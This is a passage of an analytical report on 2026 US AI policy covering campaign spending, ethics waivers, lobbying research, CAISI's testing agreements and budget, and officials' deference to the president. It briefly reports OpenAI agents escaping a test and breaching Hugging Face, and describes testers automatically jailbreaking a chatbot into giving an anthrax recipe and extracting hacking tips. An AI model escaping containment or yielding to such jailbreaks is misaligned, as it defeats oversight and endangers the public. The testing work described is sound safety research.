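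Executive orders do not require a comment period. The weeks of consultation over order 14409 gave companies a similar chance to comment, but consumer groups, independent researchers and hospitals may not have had the same opportunity. Comparing the leaked draft with the signed order does not show who asked for each change.

### Campaign committees

A super PAC is a campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The AI industry's super PACs are modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which attacked candidates who opposed its preferred rules and supported friendly ones in both parties.

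Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Public First began a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. The fundraising total below is the group's own figure, as given in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The spending and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit).

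| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Raised | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | At least what it spent |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The safety side probably spent more. Sledge analyzed federal records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost.

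That victory lost Leading the Future further donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. After the primaries, both networks mostly stayed out of close races. Days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The 41 wins are therefore weak evidence of Leading the Future's power, since many of those candidates were in safe seats. Its biggest gamble was on Darline Graham, the Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost after two linked committees spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

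These committees spend on congressional races, but the results also affect the executive branch, because the president can impose little on companies without a law from Congress. A bill must pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, so a modest group of friendly legislators can stop or weaken it. A Leading the Future spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Some money goes more directly to the president. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, and that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged to help pay for his White House ballroom. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counts $116 million from Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, mainly to Republicans. Gifts this large plausibly give donors easier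 access to officials. But none of the reporting links a particular gift to a change in order 14409, and despite Brockman's donation, Trump cancelled an order that OpenAI supported.

### Advisory posts and ethics waivers

Sacks joined the White House as a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365. A federal criminal statute bars executive branch employees, including part-time ones, from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. The official who appoints them can waive the ban in writing after finding that their financial interest is not substantial enough to affect their service.

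In 2025 the White House gave Sacks waivers for his cryptocurrency and AI holdings. Issue One reports that he sold some high-profile holdings, including Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. When the New York Times published an investigation of these holdings in November 2025, his spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

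The case for such a waiver is that the government needs people who understand the industry, and most of them have money in it. An investor with hundreds of stakes also has less reason to favour any one company than an executive who owns shares in his employer. But this second argument is weakest when a policy affects the whole sector. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws. If such a law made AI companies generally more valuable, Sacks's 400 stakes would increase his interest in the outcome.

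Sacks was still advising Trump in October, more than six months after giving up the post, and so was Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The conflict statute covers government employees, so an adviser without an appointment can lawfully press his own interests on the president. Unless Sacks held another government appointment in May, no ethics rule of this kind applied to his call about the order.

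Huang also sits on a White House advisory council on AI with Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Issue One says these seats gave the four men "direct influence over federal policy", which is probably too strong, because a council can only advise. Huang's personal access to Trump looks more valuable. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train frontier models, and export controls determine which of them it can sell to China. In July 2025, four days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the administration would let it resume selling its H20 chip to China, which the administration had restricted in April. The timing suggests that the meeting helped, though the administration was also negotiating with China over trade at the time.

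People also move between the companies and the government. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before becoming the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner there, runs the government's personnel office and is one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Their old firm is a main funder of Leading the Future. AI companies have also hired people with close ties to the administration.

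Bannon, a committed opponent of the technology companies, told Mitchell that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to Silicon Valley. At least one case counts against his claim. Kratsios, who runs the office, came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, yet he was one of the officials who took the May order to Sacks. An industry background may shape an official's assumptions without determining his position on a particular order.

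### What research on lobbying predicts

Political scientists have found less evidence that money buys policy than one might expect from these figures. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, tracked a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on. The study followed each issue for four years and included interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. The resources of the two sides explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side.

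Defenders of existing policy had the strongest advantage. Money may still do harm, because existing policy may reflect what wealthy groups won earlier. If this finding holds for AI, companies opposed to binding federal rules will usually win in Congress, since no such rules exist, and they could win even when the other side spends more. Business groups had the same advantage when they opposed a cybersecurity bill in 2012.

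When the industry seeks change, the advantage goes to its opponents. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused, with an order that, according to Mitchell, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Issue One says the order "imposed a moratorium", but a president cannot repeal a state's law.

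The study may apply less well to the White House. A president can change policy with a signature, so existing policy should be less secure there than in Congress. Clearance and last-minute appeals give it some protection, but perhaps not for long, as the revival of the testing order in June showed.

In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations that agencies had sent to OMB for review, and measured whether the text changed before publication. They used a selection model, a statistical method that corrects for non-random samples. Regulations were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied OMB. The effect appeared when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. They had also expected lobbying to work best when the groups agreed with one another.

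These results fit order 14409 fairly well. Industry had more access to the drafters than anyone else outside government, and it got a shorter testing period. The companies disagreed about the order as a whole, but the reporting describes no company that asked for a longer testing period. However, OMB publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders about regulations, which lets researchers study them, and no such list exists for executive orders. If lobbying changes regulations even when the meetings are disclosed, it may have more effect on executive orders, where nobody has to log them. That is a guess, because the missing records make it very hard to test.

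Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why public attention might change the outcome. He compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, using press coverage to gauge public attention. When voters ignored the subject, company managers nearly always got the rules they wanted, because politicians deferred to their expertise. Managers did worse on executive pay, which voters noticed. The comparison covers few countries and a subject far from national security, so it is a better source of predictions than of proof.

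AI is now a prominent public issue. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll in November 2026 that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports another exit poll result, in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. HR NEWS reported that earlier polls had suggested voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both findings could be right if the exit poll question picked up anger about data centres and electricity bills.

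Culpepper's theory therefore suggests that companies will lose influence on data centres and child safety, and perhaps on jobs, but keep most of it over details that voters never see. Few people thought about the classified threshold in order 14409 when they voted, or about whether the NSA should have 30 days with a model or 90. The accord of 29 September was still voluntary, even though it came five weeks before the election, when public concern was already high. Public attention may have pushed the White House to act, but the companies kept a large say over what it did.

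### Companies that asked for binding rules

The AI industry is divided about how much regulation it wants. Nvidia lobbies on export controls as a seller of chips, while Anthropic has asked the government to tighten them. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes how Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, one of which pledged "tens of millions" to state candidates friendly to AI. Public First and Leading the Future both promote AI but disagree mainly about who should regulate it and how strictly.

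OpenAI and its leaders have taken conflicting positions on this issue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In 2026 the company backed the voluntary testing order while its president funded the main committee opposing strict rules. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

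The obvious reason for the last change is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test. There is also a commercial reason, because a company that expects regulation anyway may prefer one federal rulebook to different laws in many states, as OpenAI said in 2025 that it did.

Twenty days after OpenAI's call, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, signed the voluntary accord. This fits better with a White House that listens most to the companies whose requests match what Trump already wants than with one that simply does what the leading AI developers ask. If the administration were simply following the developers, binding rules should have been easier to get in September than ever before.

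A company that asks to be regulated may be trying to keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for this reason. Testing a model, securing it against theft and employing staff to deal with the government cost roughly the same whether a developer has a million customers or a hundred million, so the burden is heavier for small firms. The antitrust protection on OpenAI's lobbying list could help rivals share warnings about dangerous models, but a broad exemption might also let the largest developers coordinate against newcomers.

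Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found an effect of this kind in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), a study of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They tracked the technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of suppliers fell by 15% for EU users, and because sites tended to keep the biggest ones, market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect faded within a year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

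The GDPR applied to almost every company with European customers, but binding rules on frontier models could apply to very few. Biden's reporting duty and order 14409 both had thresholds, and a start-up below them would have nothing to comply with. It might even gain customers if testing delayed its larger rivals.

The more likely losers are developers close to the threshold and those who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. PYMNTS lists rules on publishing parameters among the subjects companies are lobbying on. A developer that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model if later testing shows it is dangerous, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models would therefore suit OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models run on servers they control, even if security were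 its only purpose.

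## Government dependence on companies for models and expertise

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers, so they decide who gets to test them. When such a company warns the White House that its new model is unusually good at hacking, officials need the company's help to check whether the warning is right.

### Checking a company's claim

Suppose a developer tells the government that an unreleased model can find serious flaws in the software that banks use. Officials first need someone to run the model and a version that doesn't refuse. Developers train their public models to refuse many requests for hacking help, so a tester using the public version learns more about the refusals than about the underlying ability. A criminal who stole the model or found a way around its refusals would get that ability. If nobody outside the company can download the model, only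 the developer can supply a version without safeguards.

Officials then have to interpret the results. A model that breaks into a test network once in a hundred attempts sounds less worrying than one that succeeds half the time, but it may still be dangerous if each attempt costs a few cents. The developer's staff will usually have worked on these questions before the government hears about the model. They also have mixed motives, because an alarming result may bring restrictions but also advertises a powerful product. An official who can't repeat the test has little basis for deciding whether the company is exaggerating.

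The developer also decides when to release a model and who gets access before then. Governments can test the model once it is public, but by then hackers have it too. Anthropic gave Mythos to only one government organisation outside the United States, Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

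Officials sometimes learn about one company from another. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing.

### What CAISI's agreements allow

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do other research with the developers. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed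 safeguards. Testing can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part or comment through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the companies had not yet released. If all the evaluations came after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month.

Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can refuse to hand over a model or ignore what CAISI finds. No law requires the rest of the government to heed those findings either. The Commerce Secretary had named CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only peripherally involved in the June decisions on Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, with little effect on the outcome.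 If so, a lack of test results did not hold officials back in that case.

One main kind of test measures what a model can do once its safeguards are off, which is why versions with reduced safeguards matter. The other measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards. The New York Times watched four British testers do the second kind with a chatbot that had refused to list the ingredients for anthrax. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it gave them the list and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

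These methods work less well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. That takes more staff time per model, and there is no standard procedure for it.

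### What CAISI may publish

When NIST announced the agreements, it gave no terms on publication, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may veto a report. CAISI has published evaluations. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* mentions one from 2025 that compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI with leading American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them.

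In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) confirms that publication has stopped and adds that Congress began asking why in August. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Order 14409, also issued in June, classified the government's main test of hacking ability, which may partly explain the halt, but classifying that test would not require CAISI to stop publishing its other assessments.

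The same article reports that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources are two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Critics fear the White House will tone down findings the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

Officials can still use an unpublished result, but most hospitals and local utilities can't. Congress will also struggle to find out whether the White House ignored a warning, and the public will mostly know only what companies choose to disclose. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI's testing is worse, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

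### Budget and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much, because it also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI to about $15 million.

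| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publishes test results | Not since June 2026 | Yes |
| Proposed funding | $20 million a year, in a House bill | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 |

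The staff comparison comes from Transformer. If it counted the same 100 or so people, CAISI has at most about 33. Including the British institute's policy and operations staff would raise that estimate. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not specify the period the extra £120 million covers. Even spread over five years, it would add about $32 million a year, more than double CAISI's current funding.

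In July, Kratsios told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more at a company, and he wanted experts to come for temporary "tours of duty". At an earlier hearing, he had said CAISI should focus on standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the right figure. Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer a different explanation: House rules barred him from exceeding a $20 million ceiling.

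More money would not end the government's dependence on companies for experts. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, and the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, without naming a source. Excluding people from a company the administration dislikes makes the pool of experts much smaller.

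### Departures in 2026

Burns's successor as director of CAISI, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026), about two weeks before the deadline for the testing framework. The director of NIST has since run CAISI as well.

The White House also lost advisers. Sacks left his post early in the year for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Krishnan planned to go by the end of June. Thomas Lind, head of policy at ONCD, was preparing to leave, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise. But the Associated Press points out that Sacks and Krishnan were investors with no background in evaluating AI models. With their departures, the White House probably lost more knowledge of the industry than ability to judge test results. Sacks still had enough influence to stop the May signing.

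CISA's losses came earlier and were much larger. By press estimates, about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its staff, left in 2025 through buyouts, resignations and layoffs. The agency also had no Senate-confirmed director for the rest of that year after Trump took office. The cuts make delays more likely on the tasks that order 14409 later gave CISA, but this does not establish that they delayed any particular task.

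### Staff shortages and the speed of review

The best evidence that understaffing slows the White House comes from its review of regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews significant regulations before agencies publish them. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, examined more than 22,000 of these reviews. Politics affected how long a review took, but reviews also took longer when OIRA was understaffed and overworked. Low capacity also made it harder for presidents to speed up the rules they cared about most.

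A report published by ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, gives some idea of how much staffing affects review times. Reviews are supposed to take no more than 90 days, though extensions are possible. From 1994 to 2011 they averaged 50 days, and no year's average exceeded 62. Because the worst year was only 12 days above the long-run average, ordinary staffing changes probably delay a typical rule by days or weeks. Reviews became much longer in 2012 and 2013. Staff numbers seldom change fast enough to explain such a jump, so politics is a more likely cause.

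OIRA's staff has shrunk since the early 1980s while its duties have grown, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget Report*. But a heavier workload does not always mean longer reviews. *Empirical Tests for Midnight Regulations and Their Effect on OIRA Review Time*, a Mercatus Center working paper, found that submissions of economically significant rules rose by about 7% in the last months of presidencies, when agencies rush to finish their rules, and that such bursts shortened the average review. This can be reconciled with Bolton and colleagues' finding, because an outgoing administration has a fixed deadline and overworked reviewers can meet it by checking less.

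The finding on understaffing probably applies only loosely to executive orders. OIRA reviews hundreds of rules a year, enough to form a queue, and many come with long economic analyses that staff must check. Presidents sign far fewer orders and can push one through quickly, as Trump did with order 14409 in June. A letter that imposes export controls on one firm needs no such review.

Staffing probably matters more after a decision is signed, when agencies have to write directives, build tests and run them. *Bureaucratic Autonomy and the Policymaking Capacity of United States Agencies, 1998–2021* supports this, citing several studies of other agencies which found that those with a stronger workforce are more likely to issue regulations and enforce the law. Neither these studies nor the research on OIRA measured security decisions, where secrecy further limits how many people can work on a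 problem.

### Testing without a law

The dependence may be shrinking. The former official who told CyberScoop that the government now felt ready to test models alone credited about five years of growing understanding of AI. The official said agencies would ask a company to "just give us your tool" and do the rest themselves. The NSA has long experience of hacking and could plausibly do this for cyber capabilities. CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations also suggests that the government is becoming less dependent on companies.

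Britain has shown that voluntary access can produce quick results. Its institute published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Companies have a reason to cooperate because the testers find flaws that the companies would otherwise have to find themselves.

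But the official's plan starts with the company handing over the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that the British institute relies on developers' goodwill and that its access has been under threat. American officials have more leverage because the developers are under their jurisdiction and want federal contracts. Private evaluators have less. Amodei and Altman have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but their companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them.

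Funding from Congress could fix much of the shortage of expertise within a few years, if the White House accepted the people CAISI wanted to hire. But funding would not give CAISI the right to see a model. For that, the government needs either a new law or a credible threat against developers. In June, the Commerce Department showed that it could already use export controls as such a threat.

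## Why officials wait for a signal from the president

A department with the power to restrict a company, as Commerce has through export controls, may not use it, possibly because its officials first want to know what the president thinks. Nobody has to tell them to wait, so this kind of delay leaves few records, and researchers have to infer it mostly from what officials did and when.

### Anticipated reactions

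In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), the Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich argued that people adjust their behaviour to how they expect the powerful to react, so power can work without any command. If a minister drops a bill because he expects parliament to reject it, parliament has influenced him even though it never voted. A researcher who counted only votes and orders would miss this influence.

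Barry Weingast and Mark Moran dealt with the same difficulty in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), a study of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress rarely held hearings on the commission or punished it, which could mean either that the commission did as it pleased, as many observers concluded, or that it already did what Congress wanted. To tell which, they looked at changes in the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the commission, and found that the commission's choice of cases shifted with the subcommittee's views. The same method could work for the White House if the president's position changed while little else did.

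In the economist Canice Prendergast's model, *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a manager cannot directly measure a worker's effort, so he judges the worker's report by comparing it with his own impression. The worker does better by moving the report towards what he thinks the manager believes, and the manager loses some of the independent information he hired the worker to provide. An adviser who played down an AI model's hacking ability because the president dislikes regulation would be doing the same thing.

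### A worked example

Suppose an official is deciding whether to act on a dangerous model before the White House has taken a position. If leadership later approves, the official gains 1. If leadership reverses the decision, the official loses 5. Waiting costs nothing. If p is the probability of approval, the expected value of acting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

This is positive only if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. An official who thinks approval is 80% likely should therefore wait. If that estimate is right, leadership would have welcomed four out of five such decisions, but officials make none of them, and leadership may never learn that anyone considered them.

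Unclear signals from the president keep the official's estimate of the chance of approval (p) low. Suppose two groups of advisers are equally likely to persuade the president. If approval is 95% likely when the first group wins and 30% likely when the second does, the official's estimate is 62.5%, well below the threshold.

Changing signals from the president also lower the chance that he will approve a measure. Suppose he would certainly approve it today, but each week there is a 5% chance that he turns against it for good. The chance that he still approves is 86% after three weeks and 81% after four. If the measure takes a month to reach him, the official should not risk it, even though the president supports it now.

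If the official would lose 2 by staying silent, because people would blame them for an attack, the threshold for acting falls to p = 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if the official would lose 1 instead of 5 from a reversal. An official who can ask the president does not need to estimate p, which gives Cabinet members an advantage over the staff of a testing centre. The payoffs are invented because nobody has measured how much a reversal harms an official, so the example can explain why officials wait but not how often they do.

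### Trump's signals in 2026

For most of his second term, Trump's position on AI was easy to guess. According to a journalist quoted in The Week's *AI*, he repealed Biden's AI safety orders, lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that regulated AI. An official who wanted a new safety rule in 2025 could expect a refusal.

President Trump's position became harder to read in 2026. In April he backed government AI safeguards in the banking system and acknowledged AI's risks (Reuters, *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, 2026). He also commented on a meeting with Anthropic that the White House called productive (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026). In June, his memo pushed national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on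 AI*, 2026).

| Date (2026) | What Trump said or did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude | Los Angeles Times |
| 15 April | Said there should be government safeguards on AI | Reuters |
| 17 April | Asked about his aides' meeting with Anthropic that day, said "I have no idea" | Bloomberg |
| 21 May | Called off the signing of the testing order | Gold and Holmes |
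| 2 June | Signed a version with a shorter testing period | Federal Register |
| By 8 June | Issued a memo pushing national security agencies to move faster on AI | DiMolfetta |
| 10 September | Said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction | The Straits Times |

An official who had to predict Trump's reaction to a specific proposal could have found support for almost any guess. His positions were not necessarily contradictory, since he could want safeguards in general and dislike one particular text. His April remark was also weak evidence of his views, because he said only "There should be" after an interviewer suggested a "kill switch."

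Civilian agencies that wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in their software received conflicting signals. Trump had given them six months to stop using Anthropic's products, but by 17 April the White House was moving to give them access to Mythos. A careful manager would probably have asked for written permission before using it.

### The drug-approval remark

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying a possible executive order under which companies would release new AI models after the models had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, which usually takes years. The comparison implied that the government could block a release.

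Wiles, the chief of staff, posted on X that night that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". On Thursday a senior White House official said that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the people intent on regulation were a minority, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, a Politico report reposted by Simple News Channel. By Friday a lobbyist had told Politico that "there is no clarity", as Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* recounts. Two months later Krishnan, the departing AI adviser, was still ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS.

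Hassett had some grounds for what he said. Trump had endorsed safeguards three weeks earlier, and people familiar with the drafting told Bloomberg that early versions of the order would have compelled companies to share models before release (the report was carried by The Straits Times). Hassett seems to have publicly described an option that was still being considered in private. To an official watching this, even a supportive quotation from the president would have seemed to offer little protection.

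However, Wiles and her colleagues may simply have thought the comparison with the FDA was wrong. The draft that leaked two weeks later barred any licensing requirement. Görgen (2026) argues in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Trump's cancellation of the signing also invalidated the comparison, because the FDA does not shelve its approval rules when they might inconvenience drug companies. The correction also did not silence everyone, since on the same Thursday Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, appeared to endorse having the intelligence agencies assess models before release.

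### The missing announcement

Commerce published its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, the day before Hassett's interview. The page was gone from the department's website by Monday 11 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first returned an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the removal on 21 May, as did Gold and Holmes, but neither report gave a reason.

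Someone at Commerce may have taken the page down without an order, because the White House had spent the previous week distancing itself from model reviews. That would be what Friedrich called an anticipated reaction. Alternatively, the White House may have ordered the removal, or web staff may have been moving material to CAISI's pages. The redirect supports the last explanation, as does the announcement's presence on the website of NIST, which is part of Commerce. The timing fits the first two better. Without an email or a witness, the case is weak evidence for any of them, though the removal could still have worried staff who didn't know the reason.

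### Dismissals and rebukes

The clearest warning to officials came in April, when Collin Burns lost the post of CAISI director within days. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the White House pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked Burns and said Commerce wanted to move in a different direction.

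In both accounts, Burns's appointment ended within the week, and in neither had he made a policy decision that anyone disliked. The lesson for Commerce would therefore be to check even staffing choices with the White House first, rather than to avoid strict testing. In the same month, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI, according to a senior Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Sharing control would be a sensible precaution after such a reversal, since colleagues who took part in a decision are less likely to overturn it. But the invitation may have come before Burns left, and no source gives Lutnick's reason.

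Fall's own resignation in July should not count as a second warning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls it abrupt, and Commerce confirmed it, but this does not show that it was a punishment.

Like Hassett, Lutnick got into trouble for what he said on television. Sources told Axios that he had once been "on the outs" for going off message in interviews and for a poor grasp of what his department controlled. He regained favour after signing the June letter that restricted Anthropic, and a senior administration official praised him for "fixing a problem". Trump had called the company's leaders "leftwing nut jobs", so Lutnick had good reason to expect approval.

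CAISI's silence since June probably isn't self-restraint, though it looks that way from outside. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that the administration had "directed" the centre to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, the staff were following an instruction rather than holding back because they anticipated a reaction.

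### Officials who moved first

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not wait for a signal from the president. On Tuesday 7 April, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat* reports that the chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not.

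The first reports relied on unnamed sources, but two officials soon confirmed the meeting publicly. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Hassett called the meeting "appropriate" in a Fox News interview. Bessent told a CNBC forum that the model was "very powerful" and that some banks had better cybersecurity than others. Eight days after the meeting, Trump said there should be safeguards. He may have privately approved of the meeting beforehand, but no account of it includes this.

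The worked example suggests why Bessent could move so early. His warning needed no new law or presidential signature, and nobody could take it back once the bankers had heard it, so a reversal would have done him little harm. Silence would have hurt him a good deal if hackers had used a similar model against a bank. If the harm from a reversal is 1 and the harm from silence is 2, acting is better at any value of p. He could also ask Trump directly, and he had prepared. Torre News' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) shows that he and the vice president had been asking companies about security before Anthropic released the model.

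Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes the meeting as a private briefing for five banks. Smaller banks would have had to learn of the danger from the press or later guidance.

Ten days later Bessent joined Wiles at a meeting with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The government was fighting the company in court at the time, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had reached Wiles because "everyone's complaining". Trump said he knew nothing about the meeting. If that was true, two of his most senior aides had opened talks, without his agreement, with a company he had denounced.

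Neither of them backed down after Trump called off the May signing. The cancellation surprised and displeased both, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), another reprint, adds that senior officials met almost daily over the following months to plan possible guardrails.

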